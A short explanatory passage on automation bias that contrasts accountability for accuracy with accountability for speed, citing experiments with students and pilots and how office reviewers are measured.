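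The prediction that accountability for accuracy reduces errors is the only one here that researchers have tested by randomly assigning people and counting their errors. In one experiment, students held accountable for accuracy made fewer errors, but imposed accountability did not detectably help pilots. To hold office reviewers accountable for accuracy, a manager would have to know which recommendations were wrong, perhaps by having a second person review a random sample of closed cases. Many managers instead count the cases each person closes per hour, because the software records that automatically. This makes reviewers accountable for speed, and accountability for speed did not reduce automation bias among the students.
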